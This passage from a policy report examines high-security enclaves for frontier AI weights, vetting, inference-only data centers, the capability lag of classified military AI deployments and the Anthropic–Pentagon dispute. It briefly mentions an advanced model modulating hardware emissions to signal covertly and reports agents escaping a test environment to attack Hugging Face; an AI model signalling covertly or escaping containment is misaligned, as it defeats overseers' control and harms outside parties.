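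Systems that handle the protected weights also need shielded racks. The suggested specification reduces signals by 100 decibels, to one ten-billionth of their power. This guards against ordinary eavesdropping and the stranger possibility that an advanced model could deliberately vary its machine's emissions to send a message.

Nobody can bring a wireless device into a Red Zone, and there are no cameras, microphones or video calls. If the researcher wants to ask the method's inventors why her run is failing, she has to leave the room to call them, then describe the problem without revealing anything about the model.

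Shielding is hard to add to a finished building, yet the draft leaves open some of the most expensive choices, such as whether a Weight Enclave needs its own rack, room or building. The draft also lets a company's own security chief certify the building, though its authors are unsure how much such a certificate is worth compared with a government inspection. Work on this part continues, and a July workshop agenda from NIST (2026) lists a talk by Luis Cosio, who co-wrote the draft, on "AI705", an adaptation of the intelligence agencies' building rules for AI data centers.

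Even perfect shielding doesn't stop a spy who works inside the room. The draft puts every job into one of five sensitivity levels. All staff complete a disclosure form modeled on the one for US security clearances, and the top two levels also involve interviews with the employee and people who know them. The company repeats the screening every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. People in sensitive jobs have to report foreign contacts and travel plans. At the top level, some restrictions continue after employees leave the company.

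Only people at the highest level, which the draft describes as the one for custodians of the weights, can enter a Red Zone without an escort. At least two authorized people must be present at all times. Every workstation on the SL5 Network must be in a Red Zone, so the draft, taken literally, would require the researcher to qualify as a custodian or work beside one all day. A later version may well relax this, because few companies could run a large research group under such a rule.

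Strict vetting also shrinks the pool of people a company can hire. Thiergart argued in her talk that US clearances take too long for AI companies and that many of their technical staff are foreign citizens whom they could not replace. She also thought adopting the extreme compartmentalization of secret government programs would have "prohibitive productivity costs". These are her impressions from dealing with the companies, and nobody has measured the effect.

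Private vetting is meant to avoid those delays, but a company cannot investigate people as thoroughly as a government can, partly because it has no access to intelligence files. Thiergart and colleagues do not know whether private checks can be good enough for SL5, or whether companies will need classified contracts or new laws. They also have no settled way to screen foreign nationals to an equal standard, and they question whether privacy laws in California and Illinois would permit the monitoring they have in mind. California is a serious problem because several leading AI companies are based there.

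### Running a finished model

Many of these difficulties come from doing research behind the barrier. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes an inference-only facility. The design divides the system into strictly separate parts and joins them with data diodes, which let data travel in only one direction. Engineers would use mathematical proofs to check the rules for passing data between parts, and would leave out any feature the facility doesn't need.

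RAND concludes that companies or governments could build such a center today with proven technology. In 2024, its researchers wrote that nobody could yet achieve SL5. The new conclusion is narrower, though, because it covers only the protection of already trained models. It is also about a design, for which RAND recommends detailed engineering and prototypes as the next step.

In *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* (2026), Comer, a RAND engineer, and Young, a consultant, made similar choices from a different starting point. They first asked which losses a data center had to prevent, then removed every process and feature that was not essential. Their design has custom equipment, fixed software and no networking. Few people would work on site, and users would have to accept delays and interruptions. They also concluded that adding security controls to a general-purpose data center has "limited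 upside".

Inference suits a strict enclave because little has to change. The weights and the program that runs them stay the same from day to day, so engineers can check the program very thoroughly. The questions going in and the answers coming out are usually tiny compared with the model. Development is harder to isolate because researchers change their code all the time, bring in new data and save huge checkpoints. Large training clusters also need constant attention, since Guo and Tomlinson report that hardware failures happen daily and sometimes hourly. Each of these activities requires either a route through the barrier or someone working inside it.

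The more of a system engineers fix in place, the easier it is to protect, but the sooner it becomes outdated. MIRI considers the extreme case, a chip with one model's weights built into the metal. Such a chip could not run any other model, and MIRI doubts that industry would accept it because new models come out so often. RAND's center would be more flexible, but a new type of model might still need new software, and engineers would then have to repeat much of their checking. A custom system also fits poorly with the Pentagon's approach at IL6, where DISA expects a cloud to be a close copy of the commercial product. A close copy can take commercial updates fairly easily, an advantage that a custom system gives up for stronger protection.

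Inference also increasingly depends on outside connections, as models search current documents and operate other software instead of answering from their weights alone. A secure center restricts those connections. RAND accepts that limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access rule out many uses, and recommends the centers for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. An analyst who needs to question a model about a fixed set of secret files could work well in one, but a company that serves millions of customers could not easily use it. Thiergart asked in 2025 whether inference could continue at all at SL5, which is still a fair question for public services of that kind.

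The researcher could not use her training method in such a center, because it has no place for training. She would have to develop the model somewhere else and send in the finished weights. The weights and all the training checkpoints would first exist at that other site, where a thief could steal them instead.

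## What does separation from commercial research cut off?

A secure inference center's usefulness depends on the models people bring into it, and commercial companies develop most of those. These companies learn from one another through papers, shared software and engineers who change jobs. Frazier (2025), in *The Dangers of AI Sovereignty*, warns that treating AI as a matter of national security would disrupt this exchange by moving research into national laboratories with strict security rules. Engineers, chips and funding would move too, leaving less for open-source projects, whose software or models anyone can download and adapt. Frazier expects slower progress as a result. He gives no figures and is writing about national policy rather than single data centers, but a large enclave could have similar effects on a smaller scale.

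An air gap blocks only network connections. People can still carry data on drives, equipment and their own knowledge across it if the rules permit. Some rules also restrict these exchanges where there is no air gap.

| Channel | Effect of an air gap | Rules that restrict it even without an air gap |
|---|---|---|
| In: new models | Closes live access to a developer's service, slows delivery of weights | Bans on outside AI tools, approval of each update |
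| In: open-source software and published methods | Slows | Frozen software versions |
| In: newer chips | Hardly any | Supply chain inspections |
| In: staff from other employers | None directly | Vetting, clearances, confidentiality agreements |
| In: faults that other users expose | Closes automatic error reports, slows fixes | Secrecy about what users asked |
| Out: publications | Hardly any | Classification, publication reviews |
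| Out: spin-off products | Slows | Classification, trade secrets |
| Out: outside scrutiny | Closes remote testing | Refusal of access |

### What comes in

The clearest effect of the air gap is that nobody inside it can use models that stay on the developer's own servers. An agency can ask for a copy of the weights instead, but it will then get each new version late.

Rules can have a similar effect on connected systems. At level 4 of RAND's scheme for protecting research methods, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues rule out AI coding assistants that run on outside servers, and the loss grows as the assistants improve. The presidential directive NSPM-11 requires that no company be able to materially modify a system in use without the government's knowledge and approval, as Nguyen and Horowitz explain. The aim is to prevent "kill switches", but upgrading to a better version of a model also modifies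 the system, so upgrades would presumably have to wait for approval too.

For software and methods, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, offer a simple model that helps to show what is at stake. Money buys computing operations, and algorithms turn the operations into performance:

p = f_a(f_h(i))

Here i is the investment in dollars, f_h converts dollars into operations, f_a converts operations into performance, and p is the performance of the finished model. Both conversions improve over time, so the price of a given level of performance falls. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

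An isolated developer can fall behind on both chips and methods. The computing power that a dollar buys has doubled about every two years, and better methods have halved the compute needed for a given level of performance every eight months. At those rates, a developer that got no new chips or methods for a year would have to spend four times as much as an up-to-date competitor to train an equally good model. Old methods account for a factor of 2.8 and old chips for a factor of 1.4.

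The penalty would probably be smaller in practice. The developer would invent some methods itself and could carry in papers on a drive. Leading companies also keep many of their best methods private, so an outside developer with an internet connection would miss those too. Software is harder to keep up with than papers because it changes constantly. Even without an air gap, developers under RAND's security level 3 freeze the versions of outside packages and copy other people's code into separate environments before using it.

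An air gap hardly affects the delivery of chips, because they are shipped physically. Inspections can delay them, and RAND's level 4 calls for independent checks of the hardware supply chain. Level 4 also requires frequent hardware replacement, which might bring in newer chips sooner.

Researchers know things that never appear in papers, such as which promising ideas failed. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of researchers matter to frontier development, and notes that their skills are rare. Abiri cites research that found 47% of top AI researchers in 2022 had studied as undergraduates in China, and argues that high turnover spreads knowledge quickly between organizations and countries.

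Vetting, rather than the air gap itself, can stop these people from taking a job inside, especially if the project requires US security clearances, which are normally open only to citizens. Leaving can also be difficult. Trade secret law obliges former employees to keep an employer's secrets, and Abiri points to legal research on confidentiality agreements so broad that they work like noncompete agreements, which stop people from joining a competitor.

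Commercial software also improves because, among millions of users, somebody will soon run into an unusual bug and report it. *Implications of the AI security gap*, an essay by a member of the AI safety organization Apollo Research, argues that if a company wrote its own replacements for outside software it distrusts, far fewer people would use them, so more of the vulnerabilities would stay hidden until an attacker found one. The essay offers no data for this, and popular software also attracts attackers, as the torchtriton case showed.

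Fixes for commercial software can still cross an air gap, though they arrive late. But if a tool exists only inside the enclave, nobody outside will find its faults. And if a model gives a bad answer to a classified question, the user can't send the question to the developer, who may never learn about the fault.

### What goes out

A research paper can cross even a 1-megabit connection in seconds, so an air gap does little to prevent publication. Secrecy rules restrict it much more. For example, RAND's level 4 includes reviews of publications and strict limits on international travel, and the travel limits would keep researchers away from many conferences.

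*Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) considers classifying sensitive AI research the way the Atomic Energy Act treats nuclear secrets. The rules could cover research done outside government, and anyone who published it would face penalties similar to those for publishing other classified information. A university group with ordinary computers and an open internet connection could then lose the right to publish its own work.

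Companies also impose secrecy on themselves. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that OpenAI was developing its main projects under a system called "tenting", which keeps code, data and even conversations within each project's team. OpenAI had also air-gapped parts of its infrastructure, but tenting doesn't depend on that. According to Maginative's *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown*, some staff found the rules almost impossible to work with. "You either had everything or nothing," one person told the Financial Times. OpenAI has since refined the system. Rules like these can block spillovers even between two teams in the same office.

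Spin-off products are harder to predict. In *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment*, a paper for the think tank Chatham House, Bego (2026) writes that Silicon Valley grew out of defense contracting, and that semiconductors, GPS and the internet came out of Cold War military contracts. She thinks today's military spending on AI could help smaller countries' AI industries mature, though she calls her forecasts speculative. Such spillovers require companies to reuse what they learn on military projects, which they can't do while the results stay classified.

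Outside scrutiny of frontier AI is limited even without enclaves. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that developing a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so independent researchers can't afford to repeat the work to check it. Companies also have internal models more capable than any the public can use. An air gap prevents outside researchers from testing a model over the internet, which is one of their remaining options.

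*Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* describes the worst case. The essay predicts that a secret project to build AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can match people across most tasks) would most likely end with a superhuman system that has the wrong goals, while the small group in charge believes it has the right ones. This is one person's prediction, but a small group is more likely to miss a mistake than a large and varied one.

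Models kept secret can still get some scrutiny. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, already works with unreleased models and confidential information from developers. Its *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, from public to "internally siloed". Such evaluators could work inside an enclave if the developer let them in. They could look for known dangers, but a few vetted people would not try everything that thousands of outside researchers might.

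### Sharing the cost of a model

A commercial company pays to develop a model once and can then sell it to any number of customers, so development is a fixed cost. For frontier models this cost has grown by about 3.5 times a year since 2020, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and at that rate the largest training runs will cost more than $1 billion by 2027.

Suppose a model costs $1 billion to develop. Spread across 100 million customers, that is $10 each. If a government developed an equally good model for 500,000 people, roughly the number of "power users" on GenAI.mil, the cost would be $2,000 each. For 20,000 people on a classified network, it would be $50,000 each. These figures are illustrative and leave out the cost of running the model. The government would also have to pay again for the next model, or let its users fall behind.

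Training the final version of a model is only part of the cost of developing it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that the Chinese company DeepSeek reported spending $5.6 million on compute for the final training run of V3. That figure excluded earlier research and experiments, and analysts put the company's total hardware spending at well over $500 million. A separate government project would have to pay for its own failed experiments, including many that companies had already tried.

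A government project with access to the latest methods would still be at a disadvantage. Pilz and colleagues describe two effects of better methods and cheaper chips. An "access effect" lets more developers reach a given level of performance, and a "performance effect" lets each of them get more from the same budget. The biggest spenders benefit too, so they usually stay ahead even when everyone has the same methods. To keep up, a government project would have to match their spending. The United States could probably find the money, but it would also have to hire from the same small pool of researchers.

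Buying a copy of a commercial model avoids most of this, because the developer's other customers have helped pay for the model. The agency still has to pay for the enclave, which is another fixed cost spread over few users. Several companies and agencies could share the secure data centers that Nevo proposes, although each would want protection from the others.

### A break-even example

A developer that fears theft has to decide how much speed to give up for protection. The calculation below illustrates this tradeoff using only assumed numbers.

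A developer leads its closest rival by 6 months, and theft would erase the lead. It is considering 12 months in an enclave, which would slow its progress by 10% and so reduce its lead by 1.2 months, to 4.8 months. The enclave would also cut the chance of theft to 10%, so the developer's expected lead would be 0.9 × 4.8 = 4.32 months.

Without the enclave, the developer keeps its full 6-month lead unless a thief succeeds. If the chance of theft is p, the expected lead is (1 − p) × 6 months, which equals the enclave's 4.32 months when p is 0.28. The enclave therefore gives a longer expected lead only if the chance of theft without it exceeds 28%. A 20% slowdown would take 2.4 months off the lead and raise the threshold to 46%.

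| Slowdown | Lead if no theft occurs | Expected lead in the enclave | Enclave pays if the chance of theft without it exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6.0 months | 5.40 months | 10% |
| 5% | 5.4 months | 4.86 months | 19% |
| 10% | 4.8 months | 4.32 months | 28% |
| 20% | 3.6 months | 3.24 months | 46% |
| 30% | 2.4 months | 2.16 months | 64% |

A 50% slowdown would use up the whole lead, so the enclave could never be worthwhile. A shorter lead also makes the enclave harder to justify. With a 10% slowdown, a developer that is 12 months ahead should use the enclave if the chance of theft is at least 19%. For one that is 3 months ahead, the threshold is 46%, because losing the same 1.2 months takes away a much larger share of its lead.

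A six-month lead is a plausible starting point, since Dean (2025), in *Security Forecast*, put the American lead over China at about six months. The chance of theft is harder to estimate. Dean reports a strong consensus, in anonymous polls of security professionals, that a state would steal a leading US model before 2030. If one of them thought this was 80% likely over five years, with the same risk each year, the annual risk would be about 28%, almost exactly the threshold for a 10% slowdown. But this is the risk that at least one American developer loses a model, and the risk to any particular developer would be lower.

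The example treats theft as all or nothing, but a spy might steal only one method or an old checkpoint. If theft would erase only half the lead, the threshold for a 10% slowdown rises from 28% to 48%. An enclave is also worst at preventing partial theft, since ideas can leak in conversation.

The example also leaves out effects on everyone except the developer. The public loses something if better models and published methods arrive later, and it could lose far more if a stolen model helps criminals or terrorists. The rival's speed is fixed in the example, but the rival may slow down as well if the developer stops publishing, which would favor the enclave. A month's lead also counts the same whenever it occurs, although it could be worth much more once AI automates research.

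### How much does strict security slow research?

No sound estimate seems to have been published, so the 10% and 20% above are placeholders. People who have studied the question mostly agree that the loss is large, but they don't quantify it.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted 20 experts, who argued mainly about whether the security was worth the lost productivity. Those who wanted strong protection generally accepted that it would be expensive. At RAND's security level 5, for example, nobody may work across the most sensitive compartments, yet AI researchers often need to combine ideas from several areas. That level also includes travel restrictions and on-site living quarters.

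*Implications of the AI security gap* says research would slow down because researchers would wait for approvals, run fewer kinds of experiments, have fewer colleagues to discuss ideas with and see fewer results from other teams. The essay suggests that safety research might slow down most, because much of it involves testing the most powerful models in many ways. Its author thinks companies should accept the slowdown, but the essay gives no percentage for it either.

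In AI 2027, a fictional scenario published in April 2025, Chinese spies steal a leading American company's model weights. The company then closes most of its outside connections but keeps the fast links between its training sites, because throttling them "would impede progress too much". In the companion forecast, Dean expects the number of employees with broad access to the latest methods to drop from about 2,000 to 200 and then to about 100. These are forecasters' guesses about what a company would do, and they give little indication of how much slower the remaining staff would work.

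OpenAI's experience in August 2026 comes closer to real evidence. The company paused some work and slowed development of its Astra model because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* lists more secure research environments among the safeguards guiding its pace. The others were wider monitoring of models' reasoning and more alignment research, so the effect of security alone cannot be isolated.

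Research did not obviously collapse, either. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the number of experiments per OpenAI researcher in mid-August was the highest since the company began counting in January 2025. The new restrictions may not have had much effect by then, or AI agents may have more than made up for them.

Any slowdown would also depend on how well the company prepares. *Things I'd suggest to an AI lab CISO*, a forum post for companies' security chiefs, suggests recording which websites employees use, with their consent, and finding a substitute for each before cutting the connection. Wikipedia is easy to replace because the company can download it. Nevo similarly says that a company can develop security tools early without slowing its research. A company could better estimate the slowdown by giving similar projects to teams inside and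 outside a trial enclave and comparing their progress.

### When the developer is its own main customer

Thiergart and colleagues wrote the SL5 draft mainly for companies close to automating their own research, which lose less from isolation than companies that depend on customers. They cite a prediction by Anthropic's chief executive that AI could be building its own successors within one or two years.

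Some of this automation has already happened. Kahn reports that by mid-August, AI agents in OpenAI's research organization were doing 3.1 workdays of work for every human workday. The median researcher spent more than $600 a day on computing for agents, and those at the 90th percentile spent more than $7,000. Several teams had stopped holding office hours for researchers with technical problems because agents now handled much of that work. If the agents run on the company's own models, they can also work inside an enclave and replace some of the help researchers would otherwise get from colleagues or the internet.

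The agents are not yet a full substitute. The figure of 3.1 workdays measures effort, and an agent's day of effort may produce less than a person's. More than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours needed a human to step in at least once. Strict security could also keep researchers from using the newest models freely, because the company does not yet trust those models. Weeks before OpenAI published these figures, a swarm of its agents broke out of a testing environment and attacked the company Hugging Face.

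How much a company loses through separation also depends on what limits the pace of research. If the main limit is compute, a company may lose little by cutting itself off from outside researchers but a lot by giving up training across several sites. Outside contact matters more if the main limit is good ideas. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* notes that nobody has publicly established how far compute holds back frontier research.

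Most developers still need customers to pay for their chips. A company could keep its best model for internal use and sell a weaker one, which would bring in some money as long as competitors did not offer something better. A government agency, by contrast, usually has no research program that could replace commercial progress.

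## How far do classified AI systems lag behind commercial ones?

An agency that runs commercial models is only as up to date as the last model delivered to it. Publicly reported lags range from four days to about two years, but they don't all measure the same thing. A model can be on a classified cloud for months before anyone is allowed to use it, and companies often announce a product long before it launches. Most of the 2026 dates also come from GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's portal for unclassified work.

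### The first model on a top-secret cloud

In May 2024, Microsoft announced that it had put OpenAI's GPT-4 on an air-gapped cloud for top-secret work. A Microsoft executive said it was the first major language model to run fully disconnected from the internet, according to Manson (2024). OpenAI had released GPT-4 about 14 months earlier, in March 2023.

Officials couldn't use the GPT-4 model Microsoft had deployed for the Pentagon until the government accredited the system (formally approved it for secret data). A Microsoft technology chief declined to predict when that would happen, according to DefenseScoop's *Microsoft deploys GPT-4 large language model for Pentagon use* (2024), and it took until early 2025. *Azure OpenAI Service now authorized for all U.S. Government data classification levels* (Phillips, 2025) gives Microsoft's dates for each level.

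Those approvals cover the whole service through which Microsoft offers OpenAI's models, and OpenAI had released newer models by then. The table still counts from GPT-4's release so that the levels can be compared.

| Model | Commercial release | Arrival in government systems | Level | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, installed | March 2023 | May 2024 | Top secret | 14 months |
| OpenAI models on Azure, approved | March 2023 (GPT-4) | September 2024 | IL4 and IL5 | 18 months |
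| OpenAI models on Azure, approved | March 2023 (GPT-4) | Early 2025 | Top secret | 22 months or more |
| OpenAI models on Azure, approved | March 2023 (GPT-4) | February 2025 | IL6 | 23 months |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | April 2026 | IL5 | 8 weeks |
| Gemini, version not given | 2026 | 2026 | Not given | 4 days, according to one official |
| Grok, version not given | Unknown | August 31, 2026 | IL5 | Unknown (promised for January) |
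| ChatGPT, version not given | Unknown | August 31, 2026 | IL5 | Unknown (promised for early July) |

### GenAI.mil

The Pentagon launched its GenAI.mil portal with only Google's Gemini. The clearest lag on the portal is for Gemini 3.1 Pro. In April, a Google executive said military users were getting it "only eight weeks behind" commercial customers, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon adds Google’s latest model to GenAI.mil as usage soars* (2026). That is about twice the Pentagon's 30-day target.

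Adding other companies' models took much longer. In January, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth said Grok would go live "later this month", according to Lopez in *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. OpenAI announced on February 9 that ChatGPT was coming. By June it was promising an early July launch, according to Konkel and Kelley (2026) in *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in 'early July', OpenAI says*. The Pentagon announced both additions on August 31, seven months after Grok was due and nearly two months after ChatGPT was due.

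Some accounts place them on the portal much earlier. In February, the news site ForkLog reported that OpenAI had deployed ChatGPT there and that troops were already using Grok, but the announcements from that month do not support this. OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) says the company "will deploy" its product, though it also mentions joining "the other frontier AI labs" on the portal, which may have caused the confusion. The Department of War's release, *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership*, also uses the future tense and gives no date.

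Later reports are consistent with this. The headline *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions* (Kelley, 2026) shows that more models were still only planned on July 2. *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options* (Lopez), published the day after the August announcement, says both products launched "yesterday".

The Department of War did not say which version of ChatGPT it had added, so the model could have been recent despite the late launch. Military users also had Gemini throughout. The delays show how long it took to add a supplier, but not how far the portal as a whole was behind.

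The shortest reported lag is four days. An anonymous Pentagon official said the department had recently integrated a version of Gemini within that time of its commercial release, according to a New York Times article that The Philadelphia Inquirer republished as *U.S. military wants AI dominance, but feuds and China may thwart it*. The official named neither the version nor the Impact Level. The model most likely went to GenAI.mil at IL5, where Google's service was already running and needed only an update. If so, the claim is plausible, but it doesn't show how quickly a model can reach a secret network.

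### The May agreements on classified networks

Eight companies agreed in May 2026 to put their AI on IL6 and IL7 networks: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. The Pentagon's announcement, *The War Department Announces Agreements with Leading AI Companies to Deploy Capabilities*, does not specify which company will supply which model, or when. Federal News Network noted at the time that the date was unclear.

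The best evidence of what followed comes from Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering. In September, he said all of the work on Maven, Palantir's military toolkit, had moved from Anthropic's Claude to other suppliers months earlier. He also described Maven users' reactions to ChatGPT and Grok, Vincent reported, so at least two of the companies' models were in use on classified systems by then. Michael did not give version numbers, so outsiders cannot tell how old those models were.

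Extending GenAI.mil itself to IL6 and IL7 was still a plan in May. The August launches of ChatGPT and Grok were both at IL5.

### What a lag costs in capability

A lag matters more when models are improving quickly. Suppose capability doubles every D months. A commercial user has today's best model, while an enclave has the best model from L months ago. The commercial model is then ahead by a factor of

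gap = 2^(L/D)

With D = 4, a one-month lag gives a gap of 1.19 and a seven-month lag gives a gap of 3.4. A lag equal to D always gives a gap of 2.

METR provides the best-known figures for D. It measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model has a predicted 50% chance of completing. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) found that the horizon of leading models had doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. The 131-day figure, about 4.3 months, is close to the D = 4 used above.

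| Lag | Gap if D is 196 days | Gap if D is 131 days | Gap if D is 89 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 days | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.03 |
| 8 weeks | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| 7 months | 2.1 | 3.1 | 5.2 |
| 14 months | 4.4 | 9.2 | 26 |

The last row shows what a wait as long as GPT-4's would cost at recent rates of progress.

D may also be getting shorter. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements with longer and more open-ended tasks. Some abilities were still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Earlier that month, METR estimated that Anthropic's scores on a capability index had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated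 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). That index does not measure task length, but if growth in task length sped up by the same factor, a D of 4 months would shrink to 2.1, and a seven-month lag would mean a tenfold gap in task length.

The time between deliveries matters too. If an enclave gets a new model every six months, and each is two months old on arrival, its best model is eight months old just before the next delivery. With D = 4, the gap would grow from 1.4 to 4 between deliveries. Getting each model into the enclave a few weeks sooner would help less than accepting deliveries more often.

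### Why task length is a poor guide to military value

A gap of 3 means that the commercial model can handle tasks three times as long as the classified one can, though it is not necessarily three times as useful to a soldier or an analyst.

Most of METR's tasks are in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and results that a computer can check. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that they are "cleaner" than most real work, which depends on other people and on goals that are hard to score. The human completion times are for people new to the task, like a freelancer on a first day, so an officer who knows the job might finish much sooner.

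Models are also weaker where success depends on judgment, which is a large part of intelligence work. In METR's November update, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. Intelligence assessments are similarly hard to check, because analysts may not learn for years whether they were right.

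The statistics are more reliable than these objections might suggest. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis with more realistic uncertainty about how long people take. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, while a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The formula uses only the doubling time, so it doesn't depend on the less certain horizon estimates. The harder problem is that military value often increases in steps. A supply officer whose current model already writes good shipping plans may gain nothing from one that can work for three times as long, but a cyber unit may gain a great deal from the first model that can break into a particular network.

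The software around a model can matter as much as the model's age. One official told Vincent that work that took four hours on government systems took 20 minutes with Claude at home. The official attributed the difference to missing features. GenAI.mil could not connect to other programs or an email inbox, and the official could not build agents (AI systems that carry out multistep tasks) on it. The Pentagon had announced in May that users had deployed hundreds of thousands of agents there, so the official may have meant a more capable kind. One person's estimate is weak evidence, but it suggests that a government portal could have the latest model and still lag far behind commercial products.

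### Anthropic and the Pentagon

For a time, the Pentagon relied on Anthropic alone for AI on its classified systems. The two disagreed about who decides how the military uses a model. According to Pentagon officials quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer, Anthropic began with 25 pages of restrictions. Months of talks reduced these to the two it refused to drop, on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Hegseth replied that Raytheon does not tell the military how to use its missiles, and that such decisions belong to government officials.

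Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026) uses the court's opinion to date the break between Anthropic and the Pentagon. In January, Hegseth ordered his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On February 24, he met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and gave the company until February 27 to accept. Anthropic refused on February 26. President Trump then told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology.

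On March 3, Hegseth formally determined that Claude posed a significant supply chain risk. Three days later, the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days, or by early September. The dispute also ended plans to add Claude to GenAI.mil alongside Gemini.

Anthropic sued. The Pentagon had acted under two laws, and the cases went to separate courts, which ruled differently. In late August, a federal district judge called the government's actions "illegal and baseless", Vincent reported. On September 25, an appeals court in Washington voted 2–1 to uphold the exclusion under the other law, a 2018 act on the security of government purchases, as reported in Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The majority found ample support for the Pentagon's view that keeping Claude in its systems was a national security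 risk.

On September 10, Michael said about 90% of the work had moved off Anthropic's models and the rest was on track to follow by the end of the month. Officials had earlier told the New York Times that close to 100% of the military systems that once used Claude had switched. They may have been counting something different or been too optimistic.

### Switching suppliers inside an enclave

The migration shows that the military can replace a supplier on classified networks, but moving 90% of the work took more than six months, even with orders from the president and the secretary of war. A replacement has to go through the same installation and approval as any other new model, and software built around the old one may need changes and new tests.

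Maven moved well before the rest, perhaps because it was a priority or because one company, Palantir, could make the changes. Models built into other contractors' products were harder to remove. In mid-July, the Air Force told many large contractors to remove Anthropic's products from their weapons and control software by September 1. Within a month, it told them to disregard the instruction for now, though a Pentagon official said the reprieve was temporary.

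The NSA was an exception and kept using Anthropic's Mythos model on an "experimental" basis to test American defenses and look for weaknesses in foreign networks. Senior NSA officials argued that finding and fixing flaws in the Pentagon's own systems would be far harder without it. Switching models was manageable where others could do roughly the same job, but much harder where one was clearly ahead.

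Michael concluded that relying on one supplier had been a mistake, whatever the merits of the dispute, because any company's model might fall behind. With several approved models already in its secure enclave, an agency can switch to whichever is best without waiting for a new supplier, but it must test and update all of them.

Michael also said Maven users who had seen newer versions of ChatGPT liked it "a lot better" than Anthropic's model, and found Grok much faster than either. He led the Pentagon's side of the dispute and had reason to present the switch as a success. Some of the improvement may also have come from using a newer model, which an update from Anthropic might have achieved too.

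### How much of the delay comes from isolation?

GenAI.mil is not air-gapped, so an air gap did not cause its delays. The Department of War says its version of Gemini can check answers against Google Search. *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) reports that ChatGPT launched after "months of security testing". It is unclear how much of Grok's delay came from testing, contracts or engineering. Claude was absent because of the dispute.

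Hegseth had promised to remove such obstacles. In the January speech where he announced Grok, he said the department would treat slow contracting, testing and permission to operate as "operational risks". He also set up a team that could waive requirements not set by law, but Grok still took until the end of August.

Microsoft's dates allow a rough comparison between connected (IL5) and isolated (IL6) systems. The government approved OpenAI's models for Microsoft's IL5 cloud in September 2024 and for its IL6 cloud about five months later. That delay reflects stricter approvals as well as isolation, and may partly reflect the order in which Microsoft and the government did the work. About 18 of the 23 months between GPT-4's release and the IL6 approval came before the IL5 approval.

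GPT-4 was already on the air-gapped top-secret cloud in May 2024, so the roughly eight months or more that followed were spent waiting for approval. Isolation could explain more of the preceding 14 months, when Microsoft was preparing the first system of its kind. A second model should be easier to add because the cloud is already built and the supplier approved.

Approvals, contracts and disputes therefore explain more of the documented delay than the air gap does. A government could shorten many of these delays without opening a network connection, although some of the testing is meant to catch the tampering and leaks that make enclaves necessary. The comparison is weakest for the most secret systems, because the 2026 dates do not include when any named model reached IL6 or IL7, where an air gap would matter most.

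## What did earlier secrecy and openness do to innovation?

Language models have run on classified networks for less than three years, and there is little public information about the downsides of that isolation. Older technologies have a longer record. During World War II, the US government kept thousands of inventions secret and then released almost all of them together, so the effects of the secrecy can be measured. From 2004, the Pentagon bought some of its chips from a separate, secure supply. Economists have also studied how the military asks companies for ideas, and whether its research spending leads companies to spend more of their own money.

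### Secret patents in World War II

A patent gives an inventor a temporary monopoly in exchange for publishing how the invention works. In July 1940, Congress allowed the US patent office to order applicants to keep an invention secret for as long as disclosure might harm public safety or defense. The office would not grant the patent until the order ended. Applicants who disclosed an invention anyway risked losing the patent and, from 1941, a $10,000 fine and up to two years in prison. Applicants under an order could offer the invention to the government but could not appeal.

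The patent office issued more than 11,000 secrecy orders during World War II, on roughly one application in 25 (Gross 2022, *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*). Reviewers from four wartime agencies read applications referred by patent examiners. One reviewer's recommendation was enough to impose secrecy, but lifting an order early required all four agencies to agree, which could take two to six months. An official wrote in 1945 that the natural tendency was to "play it safe" and leave the order in place. Many of the most affected fields had commercial as well as military uses. Between 1939 and 1945, the orders covered 45% of patents in cryptography and 38% in radar.

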